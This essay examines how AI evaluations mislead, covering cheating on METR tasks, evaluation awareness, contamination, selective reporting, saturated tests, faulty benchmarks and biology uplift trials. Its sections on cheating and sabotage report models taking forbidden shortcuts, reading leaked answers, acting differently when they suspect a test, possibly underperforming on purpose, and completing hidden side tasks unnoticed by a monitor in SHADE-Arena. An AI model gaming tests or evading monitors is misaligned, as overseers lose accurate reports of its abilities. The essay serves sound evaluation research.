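An invented example shows why the rule for counting cheating matters. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It cheats on eight, and of the other 12 it solves six and fails six. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%, and the model's horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. If METR drops the eight attempts, the rate is 6 out of 12, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly 16 hours.

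Each rule also biases the result. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring how much honest work the model will do, but it may understate what the model could do if it had no way to cheat. Counting cheating as success treats reading a hidden answer as equal to solving the problem. It also raises the success rate on long tasks so much that the 50% point falls well beyond the longest tasks in the test, so the figure of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, is an extrapolation.

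Dropping the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Dropping them could also bias the estimate upwards. If a model tends to cheat on the problems it finds hardest, the remaining attempts are on problems it was more likely to solve.

A reader who saw only the first estimate would place GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer notes. Under the third, it would be far ahead of both. The reader could not have anticipated this from the interval around 11.3 hours, which stops at 40 hours. That interval reflects uncertainty under one rule, not the choice of rule.

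METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Reporting that the time horizon had failed to settle the matter was probably the most useful thing METR could do, since readers who know this can look at the other evidence instead.

Another way to deal with cheating is to close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this on a small scale for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. A correction to the card reports 11 cases in which a team of agents reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, and the agents still got eight right, which lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about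 85.9%, slightly understating the agents' ability. In a single-agent version, Anthropic marked three such answers wrong without rerunning the questions. The choice made little difference in either case because it affected so few answers.

Rules for scoring repeated attempts can greatly affect results even when no model cheats. In OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with only a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass 56% of the time, and one with a 10% chance would pass 81% of the time. The OpenAI card states this rule, so readers know that "PASS" can mean anything from one success to 16. Otherwise, many readers would assume that a model that passes can carry out the attack reliably. The rule is suitable for assessing the threat from an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but a bank estimating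 how soon it would detect an attack would find the success rate per attempt more useful.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness usually makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of tasks when it thinks the work is real, but only 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 60% of the trials, the evaluators will measure a rate of 5.2%, about half the rate in real use.

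They could try to correct for this by excluding the trials in which the model mentions that it may be in a test. But suppose the model mentions this in only 20% of trials and suspects it without saying so in another 40%. The 80% of trials that remain would then show a rate of 6%, still well below 10%. A report that gives only the share of trials in which the model mentions a test can therefore make the problem look smaller than it is.

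Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives readers some of the detail they need, because it discloses that two measures disagree and which one the company trusts. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic reported that the model voiced awareness of tests more often than recent predecessors. Results from Petri, an automated tool for auditing models' behaviour, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

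Evaluators who disclose the limits of their methods may still get too low an estimate. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits but argues that it underestimates evaluation awareness, because monitoring a model's written reasoning can't catch thoughts the model never writes down. The review also objects that the grading models came mostly from the same family as the model under test, so they may share its assumptions. It concludes that some of the card's verdicts are too confident, not that the model is unsafe.

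The measurement method also has a large effect. One way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to show it two records of its work and ask which comes from a test. In a discussion of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, one of the researchers calls the result a possibly loose upper bound, because a test is much easier to spot when the model knows that one of the two records comes from one. Counting only what the model says unprompted underestimates awareness. A figure such as "30% awareness" therefore means little unless the report also states the method.

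Models don't always behave better when they suspect a scenario isn't real. Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini sometimes acted worse when it took a scenario for a game or a simulation without consequences, according to PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind*, a brief summary of their work. So readers can't assume that the true rate of bad behaviour is higher than the reported one. The most useful disclosure would compare behaviour on more and less realistic versions of the same task and include how often the model voiced suspicion in each.

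### When a model has seen the answers

Contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data, raises scores. Suppose a test has 200 questions and 50 of them were in the training data. The model gets 90% of those right and 40% of the others, so its score is 52.5%. If human experts score 50%, the model appears to outperform them, but it would score 10 points below them on new questions.

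Contamination can make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on the test. On a test of dangerous knowledge, it makes the model seem more capable than it is, so a developer might add unnecessary safeguards. On a test of refusals, it makes the model look safer, because a model trained on the same harmful requests that the evaluators later use may refuse all of them and still comply with requests worded differently.

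To account for contamination, readers need to know when the questions became public, when the training data ends, and how the model scores on questions it can't have seen. The Opus 4.8 card provides this information for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, on which the model scored 96.7, against 69.3 for its predecessor. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) points out that the exam took place after the end of the model's training data, and considers contamination ruled out. That is right for the exam itself if the cutoff date covers every stage of training, but the model's training may still have included similar problems.

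For dangerous topics, developers can keep the questions private. OpenAI states in the August card that it never published its questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, and that a second test uses procedures that are not available online. The models' high scores on these tests are therefore probably not due to memorised answers. ProtocolQA draws on a published set of questions, but the models scored below the threshold on it. If they had seen some of the answers, their real ability would be even lower, so contamination gives no reason to doubt that they fall below the threshold.

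A model with internet access can also find leaked answers during the test, as in the BrowseComp case. This affects the score in the same way, but the date of the training data doesn't protect against it. Developers can block the websites that hold the answers. The appendix to Anthropic's Opus 5 card includes the blocklists for two benchmarks, which other evaluators can use to check for leaks that Anthropic missed.

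### The lowest of five scores

The omissions so far all concern tests that the developer reported. A developer can also mislead readers by leaving out whole tests, even if it describes the others perfectly.

Suppose a model would correctly answer 50% of all possible questions on a dangerous subject, and the developer treats a score under 45% as safe. Each test has 100 questions, so the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. A score of 45% is one standard error below the true value, so a developer who runs one test and reports it has about a 16% chance of wrongly calling the model safe.

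Now suppose the developer runs five tests and publishes only the lowest score. Each test has an 84% chance of scoring 45% or above, so the chance that all five do is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. At least one score therefore falls below the 45% line about 58% of the time. The lowest of the five scores averages about 44%, so the developer would typically report that the model is safe.

| Tests run | Chance that at least one is under 45% | Average of the lowest score |
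|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 29% | 47% |
| 5 | 58% | 44% |
| 10 | 82% | 42% |

The calculation assumes that every test draws a fresh random sample of questions, that the results are independent, and that the model's true score is 50% on each test. It also uses a smooth bell curve to approximate the number of correct answers. Without that approximation, the model gets 44 or fewer out of 100 right about 14% of the time, and does so on at least one of five tests about 52% of the time, which doesn't change the conclusion.

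If the five tests reused the same questions, their scores would tend to rise and fall together, and choosing the lowest would make less difference. If the tests used five different prompts, choosing the lowest could be more misleading. The scores would then differ because of the prompts as well as by chance, and the lowest would often come from the prompt that brought out the least of the model's ability. For a dangerous skill, that is the wrong prompt to report, because an attacker would use the most effective one.

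The developer could have made good use of the five tests by publishing all five scores. Their average has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it would fall below 45% about 1% of the time. If the developer publishes only the lowest score but discloses how many tests it ran, readers can still make some allowance for the selection. Under the same assumptions, the lowest of five scores would have to be under about 41% to be as reassuring as a single score under 45%.

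Readers can't correct for selective reporting unless they know how many tests were run. When a report gives only the lowest score, that score still comes from a real test, and its confidence interval, questions and grading could all be in order. Selective reporting also doesn't require an intention to deceive, since a team that dropped four results because each seemed flawed would produce the same report as a team that dropped them to mislead.

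A developer can leave a test out without creating this bias if it has a clear rule for combining results. OpenAI uses three tests to judge whether a model can design dangerous new biological agents, and it decides by majority. In August, two of the tests came out below their thresholds, so OpenAI did not run the third and explained in the card that it could not have changed the outcome. If each test had a 16% chance of wrongly making the model appear safe, at least two of the three would do so only about 7% of the time. The rule prevents bias only if the developer chose it and the three tests before seeing any results. A developer that ran eight tests and then picked three to decide the outcome would be choosing the lowest scores again.

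## What happens to tests that fail, are abandoned or turn out to be wrong?

A developer can still report a test it has dropped. Anthropic did so in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reporting that one of its two tests of whether the model could undermine safety checks had not worked.

Anthropic used the Subversion Strategy test to measure whether Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions to avoid being caught. A model that acted only once in many thousands of conversations could get through testing and still do damage after release. But Anthropic found the model "clearly under-elicited", meaning that the test had not brought out its full ability. The problem was so bad that the company lost confidence in the results, and it had no other test of this ability ready.

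In its short disclosure, Anthropic gave no score and did not explain how it knew that weak elicitation, rather than a lack of ability, was to blame for the result. Another developer considering the same test would want that explanation. But because of the disclosure, readers know not to treat the result as reassuring.

That left SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must finish a long task and a harmful side task while a weaker model watches for anything suspicious. Opus 4.6 completed the side task unnoticed in 18% of attempts when it reasoned at length first, significantly more often than earlier models. Without that reasoning, it succeeded in 16% of attempts, compared with 26% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage had not grown, because the new model did not improve in the setting where earlier models had done best.

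Hiding a side task is a different skill from choosing when to act, though, so SHADE-Arena can't replace the failed test. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, would proceed as if future models could choose when to act. That seems right as a default, since a test that didn't work is no evidence that the ability is absent. He adds that a model with bad intentions would have a reason to fail a test like this on purpose, so even a working version wouldn't reassure him much.

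Anthropic also left out the airline score from τ²-bench, a capability test that simulates customer service for shops, telecoms companies and airlines. It explained that the airline part still contained loopholes that the company had described in an earlier card. It published the shop and telecoms scores.

### When a test becomes too easy

Most of the tests that Anthropic gave up on in the Opus 4.6 card had worked for earlier models. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. To rule this out, the company gave its models research tasks that such a person should be able to do. Opus 4.6 did well on nearly all of them.

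| Task | Threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level computing code | 100 times faster | 427 times (best attempt) |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Write scaffolding for a weaker model | score of 0.9 | 0.975 (best attempt) |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | score of 12 | 21 to 22 (best attempts) |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
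| Write a compiler for a new programming language | 90% of checks | 98% of basic and 66% of complex checks |
| Carry out small research projects | score of 0.6 | 0.61 |

Anthropic judged most of these tests saturated and no longer useful for ruling out the threshold. It published the scores for completeness and planned to drop most of the tests. It named only time series forecasting as an exception among the first six tasks, although by its own figures the model also fell short on the complex compiler checks.

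In the first part of *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz objects that when a model aces every test for an ability, we should presume it has the ability unless the tests weren't good enough. Anthropic designed the tests so that failing them would be strong evidence that a model couldn't replace a researcher, while passing would only call for a closer look. This partly answers the objection, because a pass doesn't oblige the company to presume that the model has crossed the threshold. But Mowshowitz has a point about the tests, since none of them could have shown that the model had crossed it.

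Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey instead. It asked 16 technical employees whether three months of better scaffolding and tools would probably turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. None of them thought so, according to the card's results summary.

At first, eleven respondents thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes, because several of them had given inconsistent answers, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks. All five had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic when they reconsidered.

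Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing all this in the card. But the follow-up could only lower the count, because the card describes no similar check on the 11 who had said no, some of whom may also have misunderstood the question. If the 16 were a random sample of technical staff, five yes answers would be compatible with 14% to 56% of all technical staff saying yes, and zero with up to 19%.

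The survey respondents weren't a random sample. Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, while its earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of its models. The new sample may well be better, but the change makes the answers hard to compare with those for earlier models. Anthropic also had not decided in advance how many yes answers would change its conclusion.

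Anthropic called its case for keeping Opus 4.6 below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It therefore also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as its framework requires for models above the threshold, and published it on 10 February. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a version of the report from early March and found the evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. A written argument like this seems a better substitute for saturated tests than a survey, because an outside reviewer can look for weak steps in it.

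In the May card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded overall that the new model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison avoids the need for a test hard enough to measure the new model's limits, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the assessment of the more capable model.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its current cybersecurity tests. The model solved almost every problem in the Cybench benchmark when given 30 attempts at each, and 66% of those in CyberGym on the first attempt. "Saturated" seems too strong a word for a score of 66%, but internal testing had revealed skills that neither benchmark captured.

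### Faults in the testing software

The Opus 4.6 card also discloses faults unrelated to the tests' difficulty. For the first time, Anthropic had Claude compare results across all the autonomy tests, and it found grading failures and other problems in the software. Anthropic argued that these problems did not change the overall findings, because it ran every test 30 times and usually reported the best score.

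Taking the best of 30 attempts gives some protection against a grader that wrongly fails a few of them, but none against a model that breaks the rules, because a forbidden shortcut may produce the best score. Opus 4.6 consistently broke the rules in two parts of a test on speeding up code. Anthropic had reported the same problem for Opus 4.5, after people found it by reading the records.

Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that was testing it. A model with harmful aims could exploit such work to influence its own results. Anthropic considered the risk small for this model, partly because it had found no sign of such aims, but warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

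### An error in METR's time horizons

Some faults are found only after other people have used the results. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake.

METR fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is

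p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The calculation should pick the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. METR's software also subtracted a penalty that grew with β². Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularization, to stop a curve from following random noise too closely. Here the penalty made every curve slightly too flat.

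A simplified example shows how this could lengthen a horizon. If the data firmly establish that a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, the formula gives a 50% horizon of 4^(1/β) hours, which is about 10 hours if β is 0.6 and 12 hours if β is 0.56. For a weak model that succeeds on only 20% of one-hour tasks, the same reduction in β shortens the horizon from 6 minutes to 5. The mistake therefore tended to overstate the horizons of strong models and understate those of weak ones, which would have made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

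METR publishes its estimates on a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which has a dated list of updates. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February and made the correction on 3 March, so the faulty figure for that model stood for 11 days. The mistake was probably older. METR doesn't say when it began, but the current estimates use the same method as METR's original paper of March 2025, so some figures may have been wrong for almost a year. METR also doesn't say who noticed the mistake. The list of updates has one line on the correction, and the full explanation followed on 20 March.

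An error of 20% is small compared with the uncertainty METR had already published, which is often a factor of two in either direction. The correction prompted a METR researcher to look for other choices that affect the results, and several had larger effects than the error. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from a handful of machine learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and the researcher suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

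In another experiment, the researcher altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this was better than its real performance, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Most of the reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons but kept them inside the published intervals. A reader who knew only about the 20% correction might therefore still rely on a figure that is too high.

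METR also published an attempt that failed. Its estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain, so the researcher added extra errors to them, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon without any errors. For one flexible type of curve, the added errors sometimes kept the curve from crossing 50%, so there was no horizon to calculate. The results table has "NA" for that case, with the reason beside it in about ten words. This note may save someone else from trying the same combination.

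METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, lists the correction among the organisation's work. It also warns that the enlarged task set METR introduced in January was already nearly saturated, and that its method for measuring how much AI speeds up programmers had become unreliable.

### Flawed checks in SWE-bench Verified

The faults in SWE-bench Verified lasted longer. The benchmark has 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 to fix the faults of an older one, after three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

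Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many faults had survived this review. The company had looked again because progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one.

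They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem involved changing a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests accepted a solution only if it contained a function named "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The last seven had various other faults.

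OpenAI audited only problems that a model had trouble solving, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500. If all of them were impossible, no model could properly score above 83.6%, which would help explain why progress had slowed at around 81%.

But some models solved problems that should have been nearly impossible, because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then tested models from Anthropic and Google as well as its own, and found that each could reproduce details of some problems or their published solutions. It did not say how many of the 500 problems were contaminated. Faulty tests had lowered scores and memorised answers had raised them, so readers can't work out the correct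 scores.

OpenAI had an interest in no longer reporting scores on this benchmark, because two of Anthropic's models were slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 on it at the time, at 80.9% and 80.8% against 80.0%, according to the Opus 4.6 card. OpenAI's evidence therefore needs careful examination, but it published examples that other programmers can check, and it first noticed the contamination in its own models.

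Faults like these can affect safety decisions. Anthropic used 45 of the harder problems to judge whether a model could do a wide range of programming tasks that take people two to eight hours, and set the threshold at 50%. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, or 47%. Anthropic described all 45 problems as valid, but it published the card before OpenAI's audit. If three of them were impossible, the model would have solved 51% of the rest and crossed the threshold. The result made little difference here because Anthropic had already adopted the security measures required at that threshold. A developer without those measures might have wrongly decided it didn't need them.

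### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by software agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and one in which five engineers examined each task found 249.

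Some broken tasks are easier than intended because their tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The best pass rate that OpenAI cites, 80.3%, amounts to about 587 tasks. The engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on tasks they considered broken. Those passes could have come from correct solutions, lucky guesses, memorised answers or tests that were too lenient. Removing only the failures on broken tasks would therefore overstate what the model can do.

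Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so neither count includes any faults the filter missed in the other 445.

Corrections to published scores can also be incomplete. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic corrected the multi-agent BrowseComp score for leaked answers, as it did for Opus 4.6, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Anthropic rechecked only the best of the single-agent scores, so the others may still be slightly too high. It discloses in the list of changes at the front of the card that it did not recheck them.

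### Why a count of disclosed failures can mislead

These cases do not show that Anthropic, METR and OpenAI have more failed tests than other organisations, because readers learn of a failure only if someone notices it and decides to publish it. A developer that had 10 failed tests in a year and published them all would report the same number as one that had 100, noticed 50 and published 10.

If the second developer became fully open, it would report the 50 failures it had noticed. It would appear to have five times as many problems as the first developer, and five times as many as it had the year before, though its testing would be no worse. Anyone who ranked developers by disclosed failures would be penalizing it for becoming more open.

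Reported problems are easier to interpret when the developer says how many tests it examined. Anthropic looked for tasks on which later versions of Opus 4.6 did clearly worse than earlier versions from the same training run, since this might mean that the model had started to underperform on purpose. It found eight among about 200 tasks. It could explain six of the declines, for instance by refusals, but had no clear explanation for the other two, which were on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics, though it suspected harmless variation. The total shows readers that such declines affected about 4% of the tasks. Readers still can't tell how many problems of other kinds there were, and Anthropic warns that this kind of check could easily miss subtle underperformance.

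Readers can sometimes notice that a result is missing. Anyone who knew that τ²-bench has an airline part would have noticed its absence from the Opus 4.6 card even without an explanation. But readers can't tell from a gap alone why the result is missing. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time horizon. METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and it can stand behind the figure, but it doesn't have the capacity to test every model. It may never have started on these three, or it may have tried and got nothing usable. The following month, METR did publish its unsuccessful attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol.

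When a developer invents a test for its own use and then abandons it, outsiders don't even have a gap to notice.

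## What goes unreported in studies with people and in sensitive fieldwork?

Outsiders may learn of an abandoned plan only if the people who made it decide to talk about it. Some social researchers who study violence, crime and other sensitive subjects have done so. For *Field of Screams* (2009), Amy Pollard interviewed 16 doctoral anthropologists about the difficulties of fieldwork, and some described feeling betrayed, harassed, ashamed or silenced. *Fieldwork as Failure* (2020), edited by Katarina Kušić and Jakub Záhora, collects international relations researchers' accounts of what went wrong in their own work. In *Fieldwork Experiences in Criminology and Security Studies* (2023), edited by Antonio Díaz-Fernández and colleagues, 55 researchers write about studying crime and security.

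Researchers in these fields may not report that they lost access to a site, lost an informant's trust, came to harm, or redesigned the project halfway through. These events can change what a study shows, even when they seem like private troubles. Suppose a researcher plans to interview 40 serving prisoners, but the prison withdraws its permission after 12. She interviews 28 former prisoners instead and publishes an article about 40 people with experience of prison. The number is correct, but most of the 40 are describing prison from memory, and readers don't know that the prison stopped the original study.

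Shame is one reason failures go unreported, since a student who has lost access to a field site may fear looking incompetent. Kušić and Záhora add that methods training and published research in their field rarely discuss failure, so newcomers have little reason to think their own is normal. Researchers may also keep quiet to protect an informant, because an honest account of how trust broke down might reveal who the informant was.

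None of these works can show how often researchers leave such problems unreported, because their contributors all had something to report and were willing to report it. Even if all 55 contributors to the 2023 volume had left something out of earlier publications, the share among all researchers could be 5% or 95%. People whose fieldwork went so badly that they left research are probably missing as well.

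For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies or were running one in the summer of 2025. Of the 16 studies covered, nine were already public and four were under review. The experts did not expect the other three ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

Three in 16 is about 19%, and the true share may well be higher. The interviewers approached 53 people, and only one of those who agreed worked for an AI company. They think this reflects limits on what company staff may disclose. If so, the studies kept most secret are also the least likely to be in the sample. Even published studies, according to Paskov and colleagues, often give only the main results and omit design compromises and problems in carrying out the study.

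### How an uplift study works and where it goes wrong

In an uplift study, researchers can't observe the same person's first try at a task both with and without the AI. They therefore usually assign people at random to a group with the AI or a comparison group without it, which often still has internet access. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference too large to be chance should come from the AI. If 30% succeed with the AI and 20% without it, the risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) is 1.5.

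Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 novices worked alone on up to five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that modelled part of the work of making a virus. 77 novices could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The paper discloses enough to show how each part of such a study can go wrong.

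Recruitment is difficult because would-be attackers won't volunteer. Hong and colleagues needed novices near Boston who were free for 39 four-hour sessions, and 81% of their recruits were undergraduates. They paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. An attacker might be more determined than a student on an hourly wage, or less well educated. McCaslin and colleagues warn that incentives may dramatically affect how well participants perform.

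Some participants then drop out. In this trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 from the AI group and 12 from the other. The main analysis counted them as failing any task they hadn't completed, and a supporting analysis left them out. For one task, growing cells, the evidence looked stronger or weaker depending on the analysis.

| Cell culture task | With AI | Internet only | P value |
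|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to a group | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Only those who attended enough sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large in the AI group's favour if the AI had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when this value is below 0.05. Hong and colleagues could have published only the second row and reported that AI significantly improved laboratory work. They published both rows and had specified the first as their main analysis.

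Participants may also use the AI too little. If it would raise a person's chance of success from 20% to 40%, but half the group ignores it, the group's success rate will rise only to 30%. That figure correctly describes what happens when ordinary people get access, but it understates what a committed user could do. In the trial, some people in the AI group hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although all participants had received four hours of training in using AI. Low use alone probably doesn't explain the results, since people who used the models more did no better on the cell culture task.

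The measured effect also shrinks when the comparison group uses AI anyway. Hong and colleagues blocked AI websites and the AI summaries in search engines, but participants went home every day. In an exit survey, four of the 76 said they had occasionally used AI for the study. Removing those four changed no conclusion, though others may not have admitted breaking the rule. McCaslin and colleagues point out that participants who know each other can also share what the AI told them, so someone in the comparison group may benefit from it without using it.

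The models changed during the trial too. GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end, so the AI group did not have the same help throughout. Paskov and colleagues list nine difficulties in uplift studies, and they consider a treatment that changes during the study to be the only one native to language models. Researchers can avoid this by using one fixed version, but then the results go out of date even sooner. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that cites the trial to support a newer model's safety is relying on evidence about older models.

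### What four successes against five can show

The trial's main result was that 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the comparison group completed the core sequence, both far below what anyone expected.

| Success in the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

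The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that AI would roughly double the rate, from 18.8% to 40.4%. A doubling is well inside the interval, so the trial can't rule out the relative effect it was designed to find, and it would be a mistake to report the result as proof that AI doesn't help novices.

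The trial is more informative about the absolute difference in success rates. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the AI group's rate between about 10 percentage points below the other group's and 7 points above it. The plan assumed a gain of 21.6 points, which is far outside that range. A reader can therefore conclude that access to mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of these novices to finish the sequence in eight weeks.

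Which of these conclusions matters more depends on how many people will try. If the success rate rises from 6% to 12%, each person is still likely to fail, which matters more when only a few try, but the number who succeed doubles, which matters more when thousands do.

Hong and colleagues state that their trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. They calculate that if AI doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would detect the effect only about 36% of the time. Readers who know this will not treat "no significant difference" as evidence of no effect. The problem was not obvious beforehand, because pilot testing and expert advice had both suggested that novices would find the tasks easier than they did.

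The paper also discloses changes to the plan. When few people passed the opening task, the researchers relaxed the standard for moving on. After the trial ended, they lowered the success threshold for one core task to a fifth of its original value, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to very small counts. They made the last two changes before the analysts knew who had used AI, so they could not have chosen them to favour either group. The counts of four and five could not have been higher under the original threshold. The main text gives results only for the lower threshold, so readers can't tell from it how many of the nine would have met the original.

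Other results in the paper are more favourable to AI. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and pooling all five tasks gives an estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues label the pooled analysis as post hoc, since they hadn't planned it and added it because so few people had finished. That is a reason for caution, but the intermediate steps are a more sensitive measure than nine successes among 153 people, and I take them as a sign that some benefit is likely. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants were novices working on separate tasks, without special tools built on top of the models.

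### Should such studies test hypotheses at all?

If 153 people are too few, testing hypotheses in smaller studies may seem pointless. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reached that conclusion in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, after trial runs at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure, five using OpenAI's o1 model and the internet and five using only the internet.

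The paper reports a failed method of its own. In early runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech as well as text. They found it distracting, and its instructions often mentioned a red button that the equipment did not have. The team switched to o1 with text prompts, which seemed to solve the problem, although users complained that the answers were too long.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final laboratory check confirmed the intended product for only three of the four with AI and two of the three without. The paper's text mentions one additional success without AI on the second attempt, which would make two in all, but the results table shows two additional successes, which gives the stated total of three. Readers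 can resolve this discrepancy only because the paper lists every participant's result.

These numbers are compatible with a wide range of effects, including none. If AI made no difference, at least three of the four first-attempt successes would fall in the AI group by chance about 26% of the time. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and may have hidden some of the difference between them.

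Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that adding participants would not fix the method, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They also think that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies. They say researchers should instead record in detail what people do at each step, including their mistakes and how they react when the AI is wrong, and give these observations as much weight as the numbers.

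*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026), a set of 33 guidelines, supports part of this. It advises researchers not to read P values as pass or fail, and to collect chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to find out why an effect occurred. It also asks them to list in advance the ways the study might fail and to report everything they learned from pilots, which would include the red button.

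But under these guidelines, observation supplements a measured comparison rather than replacing it. An observer who watches a novice struggle with an AI's wrong instruction learns how AI can mislead people, but can't tell whether the novice would have done better without the AI, because the internet also contains wrong instructions.

Random assignment doesn't require participants to be alike, so differences between people are a weaker objection than they seem. Variation makes the estimate less precise, but researchers can compensate by recruiting more people or measuring participants' skill beforehand. The claim that nobody needs a yes or no also fits developers poorly, because their release decisions depend on thresholds. If the researchers don't turn the evidence into a yes or no, someone else will.

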